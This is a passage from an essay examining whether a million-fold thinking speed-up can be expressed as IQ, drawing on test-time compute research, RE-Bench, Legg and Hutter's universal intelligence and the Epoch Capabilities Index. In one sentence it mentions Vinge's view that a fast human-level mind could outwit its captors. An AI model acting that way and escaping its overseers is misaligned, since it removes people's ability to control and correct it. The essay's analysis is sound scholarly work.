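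This ceiling is no more certain than the number of IQ points assigned to each increase. The same 25 increases would add 625 points at the low end of the range and 2,500 at the high end. Scores above about 195 also don't correspond to a rank among people, so an IQ of 2,000 here only restates an amount of effective compute.

One objection is that benchmark curves have this shape by design. Nobody publishes a test that AI models can already pass, test-makers choose questions that will stay hard for a while, and scores have to level off because they can't exceed 100%. The curves would therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving. Defenders reply that the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes that the simplest scale to use. That is a fair reason to use the scale, but the width of a benchmark's curve depends on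 its mix of easy and hard questions, so it is a poor basis for converting compute into IQ.

Matching the two curves over one range also doesn't show that the match holds outside it. A child's chance of reaching a high shelf might rise from 10% to 90% over 20 centimetres of growth, or over three years of age. Three years then have the same effect as 20 centimetres, but that doesn't mean a 60-year-old is several metres tall. Similarly, the argument's defenders admit that two people 50 IQ points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in computing power. They suggest that the difference comes from more efficient brains or from a larger share of neurons doing abstract thinking, but they have not shown that either would make IQ follow the logarithm of compute far above the human range.

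Critics also doubt that longer reasoning helps as much as a larger or better-trained model. They suspect that the returns to reasoning time grow more slowly than a logarithm, or stop altogether, partly because a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This matters for fast minds because the 50 points are an estimate for training, and a speed-up gives an already trained mind more time to think without training it further. In Jones's experiment, search replaced training at a fairly good rate, but only until the network's strength levelled off.

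## How many IQ points would a million-fold speed-up be worth?

A million-fold speed-up adds nothing to the score of someone who has already solved every problem they can on an untimed IQ test. On a task that no human could finish in the time allowed, the fast mind beats everyone, so no IQ describes it. Between these extremes, effective IQ has a value, but it often depends surprisingly little on the speed factor.

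### A formula for effective IQ

Take a set of tasks, and let S(q, t) be the average score of ordinary-speed people with an IQ of q who have time t to work on them. A mind that thinks like a person of IQ q, but s times faster, gets through s × d of thinking by a deadline d, so it should score S(q, s × d). Its effective IQ, E, is the IQ of the ordinary-speed people who would get the same score by the same deadline:

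S(E, d) = S(q, s × d)

If s is 1, effective IQ is the mind's own IQ. For any other speed, we can't solve the equation until we specify the tasks and the deadline, because S is a different function for each set of tasks.

We also need to know how much faster brighter people are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every 10 IQ points halve the time a person needs for a task. If the task takes an average person a time T, which is longer than the deadline, then the ordinary-speed person who only just finishes has an IQ of

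E = 100 + 10 × log₂(T ÷ d)

The speed factor only has to be large enough for the fast mind to finish by the deadline. Speed beyond that does not change the result.

### One mind under three deadlines

The table applies this invented rule to a mind with an IQ of 100 and a speed factor of a million.

| Deadline | Subjective time | Task | Time an average person needs | Effective IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
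| 1 second | 11.6 days | A puzzle | 64 seconds | 160 |
| 1 hour | 114 years | A short report | 8 hours | 130 |
| 1 year | 1 million years | A research project | 4 years | 120 |

A mind only 64 times faster than a person would have the same effective IQ on all three tasks. To use the whole million-fold speed-up within a year, the mind would need a task that takes an average person a million years. The rule then gives an effective IQ of 299, but nobody alive ranks above about 195. By the same rule, a person at 195 would be about 720 times faster than average, so the top of the human IQ range corresponds to less than three of the speed-up's six orders of magnitude.

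Real tasks don't follow such a neat rule, especially at one second. The students in Gonthier's experiment took an average of 21 seconds on the easiest matrix puzzle even when they were hurrying. Even the brightest person would be unlikely to take in the eight figures and eight options in one second, so the effective IQ of 160 in the first row is probably undefined in practice.

When the time limit is an hour, the value of the speed-up depends on the task. With no time limit, Gonthier's students took about 12 minutes to do 18 puzzles, and the slowest took half an hour. If more time would not have improved their scores, a fast mind with an IQ of 100 would do no better on the puzzles with 114 years of thinking than an average person does in the hour, so its effective IQ would be 100. But a quick typist needs about 28 hours to type a 100,000-word book, so no human could match the fast mind at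 writing one in an hour.

A year is more than enough time for any IQ test, so the effective IQ on such a test is again 100. It is higher only on work that would take an ordinary person more than a year.

### A problem that nobody has solved

In a year, the same mind could put a million years of thinking into a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. If 1,000 specialists have each spent 40 years on the problem, they have put in 40,000 years between them, so the fast mind would put in 25 times as much.

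If the sped-up mind succeeds, it has done in a year what none of the specialists managed in a career. Its effective IQ on this problem is then higher than theirs, but we can't say how far above, because no person has succeeded and so the equation for effective IQ has no solution. If it fails, its result is the same as that of everyone else who failed, whether their IQ was 100 or 160, so the equation has many solutions.

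Using the chance of success instead of pass or fail helps only if we can estimate that chance for people. Specialists have failed for a combined forty thousand years, so the chance that one of them succeeds in any given year is probably very small, but we can't tell whether it is one in a hundred thousand or zero. The specialists have also probably tried many of the same ideas, and a single mind might spend most of its million years repeating itself.

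### Seven ways to convert a million into IQ

People who turn a million-fold advantage into an IQ may be multiplying different things by a million. The table starts from an IQ of 100 each time. The results illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict what any machine would score.

| What changes | Calculation | Points gained | Resulting IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking time on an untimed test | No change once at the power limit | 0 | 100 |
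| Thinking time on a test with a severe limit | 0.59 × 15 | At most about 9 | 109 |
| Rarity | From 1 in 2 to 1 in 2 million | 73 | 173 |
| Odds of answering a question correctly | 3.14 × 50 | 157 | 257 |
| Thinking time, at b points per tenfold increase | 6 × b | 6b | 100 + 6b |
| Thinking time, at the rate for training compute | 6 × 50 | 300 | 400 |
| The score itself | 100 × 1,000,000 | 99,999,900 | 100 million |

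The first two rows use the definition of effective IQ correctly. A 10-minute limit lowered the scores of Gonthier's students by 0.59 standard deviations, partly because of the visible countdown, so extra time could restore at most 9 points on that test. A tighter limit would give a fast mind a larger advantage. Scores rose by 22 to 30 points in the experiment that gave people 2.5 times as long.

A score's rarity has no fixed connection with speed of thought. One person in two million reaches an IQ of 173, and the calculation would be the same for a million-fold advantage in anything else. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay on how far AI might advance beyond the best human experts, uses nearly the same figure. It puts the best person in a profession of two million about five standard deviations above the median, which would be 75 IQ points.

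The odds row depends on how sharply success rises with IQ. When a person's chance of answering a question goes from 10% to 90%, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. A million is about 81^3.14, so if each 81-fold increase takes 50 IQ points, a million-fold increase takes 3.14 × 50 = 157. An 81-fold increase takes only 25 points on some questions and 70 on others, which gives a range of 79 to 220.

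We can check the 50 points against a scale psychologists use. *Relative Proficiency*, a chapter on interpreting test scores, describes W scores, which measure people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one log-odds scale. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success always takes 40 W units. *WJ-IV W_score functions*, an anonymous spreadsheet based on the manual of the Woodcock-Johnson IQ test, lists a standard deviation of about 10.5 units for adults, so 40 units are worth about 57 IQ points, and a million-fold rise in odds is worth about 180.

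But a million times the thinking time rarely multiplies the odds by a million. In chess, a million times the computing power would multiply the odds of winning by only about 4,300 if the past trend held. By the same conversion, that would be worth 95 IQ points instead of 157.

### Why a fixed gain per tenfold is hard to pin down

If every tenfold increase in thinking time added the same number of IQ points, b, then a million-fold speed-up would add 6b. This method correctly applies the factor of a million to thinking time, and it would suit a task on which returns were logarithmic, but b is hard to choose.

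Gonthier found that students with a 20-minute limit scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those with a 10-minute limit. That is about 3 IQ points for one doubling, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A million-fold speed-up is almost twenty doublings, so at that rate it would be worth about 63 points. Extrapolating in the same way from the experiment that allowed 2.5 times as long gives 340 to 450 points.

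Tijmstra and Bolsinova took an even steeper estimate, 3.3 units of ability per unit of log time, from experiments on simple tasks with strict time limits. One unit of ability in their simulation is one standard deviation, so at that rate a million-fold speed-up would be worth about 680 IQ points. But on such simple tasks, people would get everything right long before they had that much time.

All three calculations extrapolate from a small range of time to six orders of magnitude. The 2.5-fold increase covers only 0.4 orders of magnitude. The estimates also come from the part of the curve where people are short of time, so they provide little evidence about what happens after the curve levels off.

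### Why the rate for training doesn't apply

The 300 points come from the argument that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth about 50 IQ points. Even if that is right, it applies to training, which changes the strengths of the connections in a model and so changes what the model can work out. Running a trained model faster doesn't change its connections, so given the same input and random choices, it produces the same answer sooner.

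Redwood Research's rough model counts speed and quality separately. In this model, each tenfold increase in effective compute allows three times as many copies of an AI, makes the AI 1.25 times as fast and improves its quality by 1.2 standard deviations. Six tenfold increases would make the AI about four times as fast and improve its quality by 7.2 standard deviations, or 108 IQ points. Nearly all of those points would remain if the designers gave up the extra speed.

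The essay describes the error bars on the 1.2 as "huge". The figure rests partly on comparing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute and did about one standard deviation better on exams designed for people. An estimate based on the link between brain size and IQ gives two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase. None of these comparisons involves running one fixed model at different speeds.

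A company with much faster chips could run a larger model at the old speed, and that model might well have a higher IQ. But it would be a different mind that someone would have to train, and faster chips for running the old model don't supply the compute for training. Under a common rule for training language models, the amount of text grows in proportion to the size of the model, so a model a million times larger needs a trillion times the training compute.

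Multiplying the score itself has even less to do with speed, and IQ has no true zero that would give the product a meaning.

### Faster than anyone and still wrong

People read silently at about four words a second, so in a four-hour afternoon a person can read 57,600 words, a little over half of a 100,000-word book. A mind a million times faster would read 576,000 such books, about the contents of a large library. Someone who read ten times faster would finish fewer than six. No increase in IQ would let a person read a library in an afternoon, so effective IQ is undefined for this task.

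In one afternoon, the same mind might read the library, which is more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and then try a matrix puzzle that most people with an IQ of 130 solve and most people with an IQ of 100 never solve. If the puzzle is beyond its power limit and nothing in the books helps, it will still fail, so its effective IQ on such puzzles is 100.

Combining the two tasks into one test doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the examiner weighs reading against reasoning. If the test has 1,000 questions about the books and ten puzzles, the fast mind gets a higher total than any ordinary person could. If candidates must also solve most of the puzzles to pass, the fast mind fails, and the brighter person may fail too. Bostrom makes a related point in the pages that *Superintelligence 5* summarises, where he says that forms of superintelligence differ in their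 "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is especially good at.

Redwood Research tries to extend the scale to rarer people by imagining the best member of a profession from many copies of the Earth. If each Earth has two million people in the profession, someone seven standard deviations above the median would be the best from about 400,000 Earths. Human variation probably stops at around seven to nine standard deviations, because there are physical limits on what a human brain can do. Redwood Research suggests that the best Go AI we could build might beat the best player from any number of Earths. Likewise, the best reader from any number of Earths probably couldn't read 576,000 books in an afternoon.

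A scale can continue past the best human if its scores can be converted into an underlying unit. Suppose runners average 6 metres a second with a standard deviation of 1, and we score them as we score IQ. A car travelling at 60 metres a second would score 910. No runner could reach that score, but it has a clear meaning because we can convert it back into metres per second. Effective IQ has no such unit, since the only way to measure a mind's effective IQ is to look for a person who does equally well.

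### How to measure effective IQ

To give effective IQ a sound empirical basis, researchers would have to measure S(q, t) over several orders of magnitude of time. Gonthier compared time limits that differed by a factor of two, and each student worked under only one of them. Tijmstra and Bolsinova point out that drawing a person's curve requires their results at several speeds, which ordinary testing doesn't provide. Goldhammer (2015) argues in *Measuring Ability, Speed, or Both?* that researchers need to control how long people spend on each question, because people otherwise choose their own balance between speed and accuracy.

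A million-fold range of thinking time is possible even with human volunteers. Deadlines could range from ten seconds to ten million seconds, which is 116 days of continuous thought or about 350 eight-hour working days. The volunteers would need good reasons to keep trying, and they would remember problems they had already attempted. Researchers would therefore need many different problems of known difficulty, and volunteers with a wide range of IQs.

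*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to find the difficulty of longer tasks. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI models' successes and failures, using a version of the Rasch model in which some tasks can separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. Across 170 tasks, mostly in software, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people had taken, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied that time by 2.26. On a separate set of cybersecurity challenges, 92% of the predicted times were between half and double the time people had taken.

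On that scale, a task that takes people a million times longer is about 17 units harder. But a task that takes an expert 100 hours may need knowledge or insight that someone who fails it in one hour would still lack after 100 hours. Researchers could use the scale to choose problems, but they would still have to vary the time each person has.

Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can erase their memory of a problem and start again. But the experimenter has to set the amount of thinking. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) notes that a model normally determines the length of its own reasoning. If it writes more on hard questions, its long answers could be wrong more often even when the extra reasoning helps.

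In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 350 tasks without changing the models. They capped the computation at two or four times the budget of a single answer. With four times the budget, one model's success rate in competition mathematics rose from 77% to 87%, which roughly doubled its odds of success. On programming tasks, letting the models write three programs and choose one lowered their success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points. When the researchers submitted the first available program whenever a model failed to return a usable choice, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points.

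Yang and colleagues therefore treat each success rate as a result for the stated tasks, budget and method, rather than "an intrinsic property of the model". An effective IQ would have to be reported with the same details and tested over a much wider range of budgets, since a million-fold increase is about ten successive fourfold increases.

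## Can enough speed make up for a lower quality of thought?

Speed can make up for a lower quality of thought if a mind already has a method that would eventually work, or can learn one. A mediocre bookkeeper who worked a million times faster would get through more accounts than any brilliant colleague. But if a mind has no such method and can't find one, extra speed only makes it fail sooner. Much of the disagreement about fast machines is over whether human minds have such a limit, as dogs' minds seem to.

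### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would get through those thousand years in under nine hours. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) used the same example to argue that faster computers won't by themselves lead to runaway machine intelligence, since a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh accepts that faster computers help researchers train AI on more data. But human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which he doubts a higher clock speed can replace.

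Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, is less sure about the dog and thinks it might learn to play a decent game with thousands of years of training, because its brain is a neural network much like ours. Some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, which suggests that brain structures are quite flexible. Yampolskiy also compares the dog to the Intel 286, an old processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster.

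These comparisons are weak evidence that speed could make up for a dog's lower quality of thought. The people with missing tissue still had human brains. A faster 286 could recognise speech only if a programmer gave it a speech-recognition program, and the dog has no such program for chess. Thousands of years of training would also require a trainer to work for thousands of years, while Vinge's dog has only its own thoughts. If the trainer worked at ordinary speed, a one-second command would last 11.6 days for the dog. Still, Yampolskiy is right that nobody has run the experiment.

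### Starting from a human mind

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) give two short replies to the dog argument in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. One is that engineers might copy a human brain, and the copy would start with whatever people have and dogs lack. *Einstein Years* (2022) describes such an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagined a simulation of Einstein's brain running a thousand times faster. Aaronson argued that it couldn't solve every problem, but that we could safely call it superintelligent in theoretical physics.

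This is a good answer to anyone who uses the dog to argue that speed can't produce superhuman results, but not to Vinge, who already believed a fast human mind could outwit its captors. He used the dog to suggest that some other mind might be as far above ours as ours is above a dog's, and a faster Einstein would not necessarily be such a mind.

Vinge also doubted that a fast human mind would stay productive. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and he thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, three thousand years of thought take about 26 hours of outside time. No human brain has run for thousands of years, so we don't know whether he is right, but a fast mind that kept having the same thoughts would gain little from more time.

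Everitt and colleagues' second reply is that a machine could improve the quality of its thought by acquiring better mental representations. They take this idea from Kaj Sotala, who studied how people become experts.

### What a fast learner needs

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes expertise as mental representations, learned patterns that experts use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next. Experts can often see at once what to do, while novices try to reason their way to an answer and often do badly anyway. In one case, a firefighter ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot and too quiet for an ordinary kitchen fire. Moments later the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. He had learned what a kitchen fire should be like, and a novice might have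 noticed nothing wrong even if he thought faster.

If quality of thought consists largely of such patterns, a fast mind could improve by practising, but practice works only with feedback. Sotala cites a review which found that weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly even with experience. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, but analysts may never do so. Without feedback, a fast mind could keep repeating the same mistake however long it practised.

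Some of this feedback is already recorded, so a fast mind wouldn't have to wait for it. An earlier version of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that chess players improve by studying old games, guessing each move a grandmaster made and then checking. A fast mind could learn in the same way from published proofs or online conversations. Physics would probably require new experiments, so a fast Einstein could run out of data while he still had plenty of time to think.

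Practice may not improve every part of thinking. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. Working memory may depend on how the brain's networks are arranged, in which case adding computer memory to a simulated brain would not remove the limit. Someone sped up a million times could run a million times as many mental simulations, but each would be as small as before. They could write down the results and combine them, as people already do with pencil and paper, but it is unclear whether many small simulations can always replace a large one.

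### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

A fast mind still needs feedback, so the effect of its speed probably depends on what else speeds up. Hutter considers the possibilities by imagining simulated people in a simulated world.

| What runs faster | Thinking between observations | Decisions, for the same amount of the mind's own time |
|---|---|---|
| Mind and world together | The same | No change |
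| World only | Less | Better informed but less carefully reasoned |
| Mind only | More | More carefully reasoned but less well informed |

If the people and their world speed up together, nobody inside can tell. Their conversations and discoveries follow the same course as before. If they had a window onto the outside world, they would see everyone outside slow down but would have no reason to think those people had become less intelligent.

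Speeding up a mind but not its surroundings gives it more time to think about each thing it observes. Suppose a weather forecaster receives a new satellite picture every 15 minutes. If she thinks a million times faster, she waits 28.5 years of subjective time for each one. The first few hours of extra thought might improve her forecast a lot, but eventually she would have learned everything she could from the last picture. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what a mind can do with so little information. She still loses nothing in real time, since she gets the same pictures as her colleagues and has longer to study each one.

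Hutter then asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it always gives the same output for the same input but runs faster. If it is, a better chip makes a program more intelligent without changing its method. But if it isn't, we can't give any credit for finding a quicker method. Suppose a teacher asks two pupils to add the numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in order, while the other notices that they form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Both answer 5,050, but most people would call the second pupil cleverer.

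Chess is a more extreme case. A short program could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. Quality of thought is usually defined as what a mind can work out when time is not the limit, and by that definition this crude program is better than the chess engine Stockfish. But Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games. If the program had examined a billion games a second since the Big Bang, it would have covered about 4 × 10^26 of them. At a million times that speed, it would have covered 4 × 10^32, which is still far too few for it to choose its first move.

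Hutter's own example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that would make the best possible decision in any situation if it had infinite computation. AIXI falls short of a perfect mind only in speed, but nobody could ever build a computer fast enough to run it. Other methods stop improving before they reach the best possible result, however long they run, especially when they have to learn about a complicated world. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly.

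That is true when we compare minds of different designs, or allow them infinite time. The distinction is much easier to apply to one particular mind, because we can keep its method fixed, run it a million times faster and see which new problems it solves. The perfect chess program would solve no new problems, because a million is very far from infinity.

### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that any other mind can. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

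Computers are universal, meaning that any one of them can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are universal too. If we lack the speed or memory to understand something, we can use a computer, much as people have always used pencil and paper. He argues that any other obstacle would make part of the world impossible to explain, an idea he compares to a belief in the supernatural. He calls people "universal explainers" and guesses that any true AI would be one too.

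Patel asked Deutsch to defend this view in a podcast interview, *David Deutsch*. Deutsch said that a faster machine would not stay ahead of us, because we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind, but only if someone first made intricate changes to its neurons. So he doesn't think an ape, or presumably a dog, could become like us just by thinking for longer. He disagrees with Vinge about minds above ours, because he thinks people have already crossed the only threshold that matters.

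Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that nearly all of them have adequate brains but lack the necessary ideas. He compared them to someone who has never wanted to learn Mandarin enough to do the work. Patel then asked why identical twins who grow up apart have such similar IQs. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some trait the twins share without realising it. That is possible, but until someone identifies the trait, inherited differences in the brain are a simpler explanation.

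Even if Deutsch is right, these people would still have to learn or invent the missing ideas, however fast they thought, and he doesn't estimate how long that would take. Someone who could work out quantum theory in a billion years would count as a universal explainer, but with a million-fold speed-up they would still need a thousand years.

Deutsch's inference from being able to run any program to being able to understand anything is also open to doubt. One commenter on his view points out that a child could learn the rules for manipulating symbols in logic without knowing what they were for, and then couldn't work out a rule again if they forgot it. The comparison with the supernatural is too hasty. Dogs can't understand prime numbers, but that doesn't make prime numbers supernatural. Deutsch can reply that dogs don't explain anything, whereas people became universal in a single jump. But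 he describes this jump as a tentative assumption, and it is the point that Vinge and Rees would dispute.

### Simulating a cleverer mind by hand

*The universality of computation and mind design space* suggests that if people can carry out any computation, they should be able to carry out the computations of a cleverer mind. It notes that a person could simulate an unfamiliar mind instead of trying to imagine its thoughts. In principle, they could do so with pencil and paper.

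Suppose Ben has a complete listing of a language model that is cleverer than he is, and he can do one arithmetic operation every ten seconds. By Ege Erdil's estimate, a large model needs at least 100 billion operations for each token, so Ben would take about 32,000 years to produce one. If he worked a million times faster, he would need 11.6 days per token and about 21 years for a page of 500 words. At Erdil's figure of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, simulating one second of its thought would take the faster Ben about 317 years.

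A million-fold speed-up is therefore not nearly enough to make hand simulation useful. Ben would do better to build a computer, but he would still need the right program, and his speed doesn't give him one. If he searched for it blindly, running a million times faster would let him find a program only about 20 bits longer.

If someone does give Ben the program, its answers will be cleverer than his own, but another patient clerk would get the same answers from it. Ben might not understand any of them, like the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing the language. Some people would say that the understanding belongs to Ben and his papers together, but even then the extra cleverness comes from the program.

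### The same kind of mind with better equipment

Some critics think the word "superintelligence" is misleading for a related reason. The machines that people describe have faster processors, more memory and an easy way to share knowledge, but these critics argue that they would still do the same kind of thinking. In their view, there are only a few basic ways to deal with a problem, such as moving resources around or reinterpreting the information, and a mind that does them all well has no further kind of intelligence to gain. They add that an expert can explain anything to a willing learner who has enough time, and they would not call a machine's answer intelligent if it were impossible to explain to us.

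But following an explanation is much easier than finding it. Many physics students learn general relativity, but hardly any of them could have invented it. A machine might therefore discover things that no person would have found, even if it could explain them all to us afterwards. Minds can also differ greatly in how well they use the same basic methods. A beginner and a grandmaster both choose chess moves by looking ahead and judging the position, but the grandmaster does it far better.

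Bostrom counts quality as a separate form of superintelligence because of gaps in ability. As Sotala reports, he points to animals that can't match human abilities even after intensive training, and to people who have difficulty with one kind of thinking, such as social understanding. More time might help in some of these cases, but a lack of time doesn't seem to be the cause.

Better equipment and better quality can also go together. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet people can do much that chimpanzees can't. Sotala's earlier version cites Yudkowsky's argument that if size were the whole explanation, getting from chimpanzee to human intelligence would have taken much less time, because evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly. Some of the improvement probably came from better ways of using the extra tissue.

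In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson also considers quality, imagining a machine whose insight exceeds that of the mathematician John von Neumann by as much as von Neumann's exceeded the average person's. The psychologist Steven Pinker compares this to imagining Superman. He argues that real machines may be faster or stronger than people in particular ways, but that no single "superpower" explains all these advantages. Aaronson replies that the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limited human evolution, so there is little reason to think that our brains are near the best that physics allows. This is a good reason to think better minds are possible, but it doesn't establish how much better they could be.

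A fast mind might still reach higher quality indirectly. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A fast mind of human quality could spend centuries of subjective time on AI research and design a mind better than itself. People have already done this in chess by building programs that play far better than any person. This is probably the best way for speed to make up for lower quality, though it works only if the fast mind is good enough to find a better design.

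### More scientists, but not more Einsteins?

The history of science offers some evidence on whether more thinking can replace better thinking. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists. Between 1800 and 2000, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter blames the way science is organised, since researchers can read only a tiny fraction of what others write.

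Another explanation is that earlier scientists made the easiest discoveries. A physicist in the same discussion describes research on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Later ones required stacking several delicate layers without letting them touch in the wrong place.

We can't tell from the counts which explanation is right. The counts may also understate recent progress, because people who compile lists of great discoveries tend to choose a similar number from each period. If poor communication is the main problem, a single fast mind could do better than a million ordinary scientists, because it would not have to read a million colleagues' papers.

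### AI agents and experts with the same deadline

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts in its 2024 benchmark RE-Bench. The tasks were open-ended problems in AI research, such as making code run faster. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents' speed made up for lower-quality work when time was short, but the experts made better use of extra time.

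According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the experts could use AI tools during their eight hours, which may have raised their scores. The 32-hour totals combine several separate attempts, so they don't show what a person or an agent could do with 32 hours of continuous work on one solution.

RE-Bench tested models from 2024. Newer models can complete much longer tasks, but that doesn't show how much they gain from extra time. Yang and colleagues measured how much models gain from more computation but did not give people extra time for comparison. To learn whether people still gain more from long deadlines than models do, researchers would need to give current models and human experts the same problems and let each work on a single attempt for several days.

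## Can machine ability be put on a scale that allows ratios?

Some measures of machine ability allow ratios, but none measures intelligence as a whole. The clearest example is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It has a true zero and a familiar unit, so "a million times longer" means a definite amount of human work. With most other scores, as with IQ, the ratio between two scores depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. The choice of scale now matters in practice because OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

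### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a score for any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. To get the score, we multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight, which is larger for simpler environments, and add up the results for every environment that a computer could produce:

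Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward, from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A person who earned rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 would score 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.575. A perfect agent would score 0.875, only about 1.5 times as much.

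In the full version, the weights add up to no more than 1 and no reward exceeds 1, so no agent can score above 1. The ratio between any agent's score and a human's is therefore at most 1 divided by the human's score. If a person scores 0.1, no agent can be more than ten times as intelligent as that person. A million-fold advantage is possible only if people score one millionth or less.

Nobody can compute the human score, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language we use to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can give even a very poor program a score close to the maximum.

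Speed does not affect universal intelligence. The environment waits for each action, so a program earns the same reward whether it takes a second or a million seconds to decide.

### IQ tests for AI systems

TrackingAI, a website run by Maxim Lott, gives AI models the puzzles from Mensa Norway's online IQ test and a second test that has never been online. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa puzzles but 116 on the unpublished test. By mid-2026 the best models had scored about 125 on an unpublished test, which would put a person ahead of about 95% of others.

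The 20-point gap between o3's two results probably arose because the public puzzles, or discussions of them, were in its training data. Test publishers assume people haven't seen the questions. They also assume everyone does the same task, but TrackingAI describes the figures in words for models that can't process images, which removes the visual part of the puzzle.

Even without these problems, we could infer less about a model than about a person from a score of 125. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the link between IQ and other mental abilities is a fact about humans.

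If a publisher normed a test on AI models instead of people, with the average model at 100, a company could raise its best model's IQ by releasing dozens of weak ones. Norms based on people are much harder to manipulate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks become too easy for the best models within one to three years, so no single test can track progress for long. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the Rasch model, with a whole benchmark in place of a question:

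expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch gives each AI model one capability number, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the results together. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models were tested on both of the benchmarks involved.

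Epoch chose the zero and the size of a point on its scale. It first gave GPT-5 (2025) a score of 2.7, then changed the scale to fix the same model at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130.

In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is 1.16 times GPT-5's score of 150. If Epoch had fixed the two older models at 0 and 20 instead, Fable 5.2 would score 44 and GPT-5 would score 20. The ratio would then be 2.2, but the difference would still be 24 points.

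Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 24 points is less than two years of progress. Multiplying an ECI score has no meaning and gives absurd results. For example, a score a million times GPT-5's would be 150 million, which would take almost 11 million years to reach at that rate.

A million-fold rise in the odds of success does have a meaning, though it takes more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for some benchmarks than for others. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 19%. The odds of success are 2.7 times as high for the model with about three more points. At that rate, a million-fold rise would take about 44 points, or three years at the recent pace of improvement. This is a rough estimate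 because it comes from only two results.

Even the differences between ECI scores depend on the shape of the curve Epoch assumes. Epoch uses the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, varying only its position and steepness, much as IQ testers use a normal curve. Another shape might fit the results equally well but make some differences between scores larger and others smaller. New benchmarks can also make steady progress look like acceleration if they separate models more sharply than the old ones did.

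A single index also hides differences between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167.

A high score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

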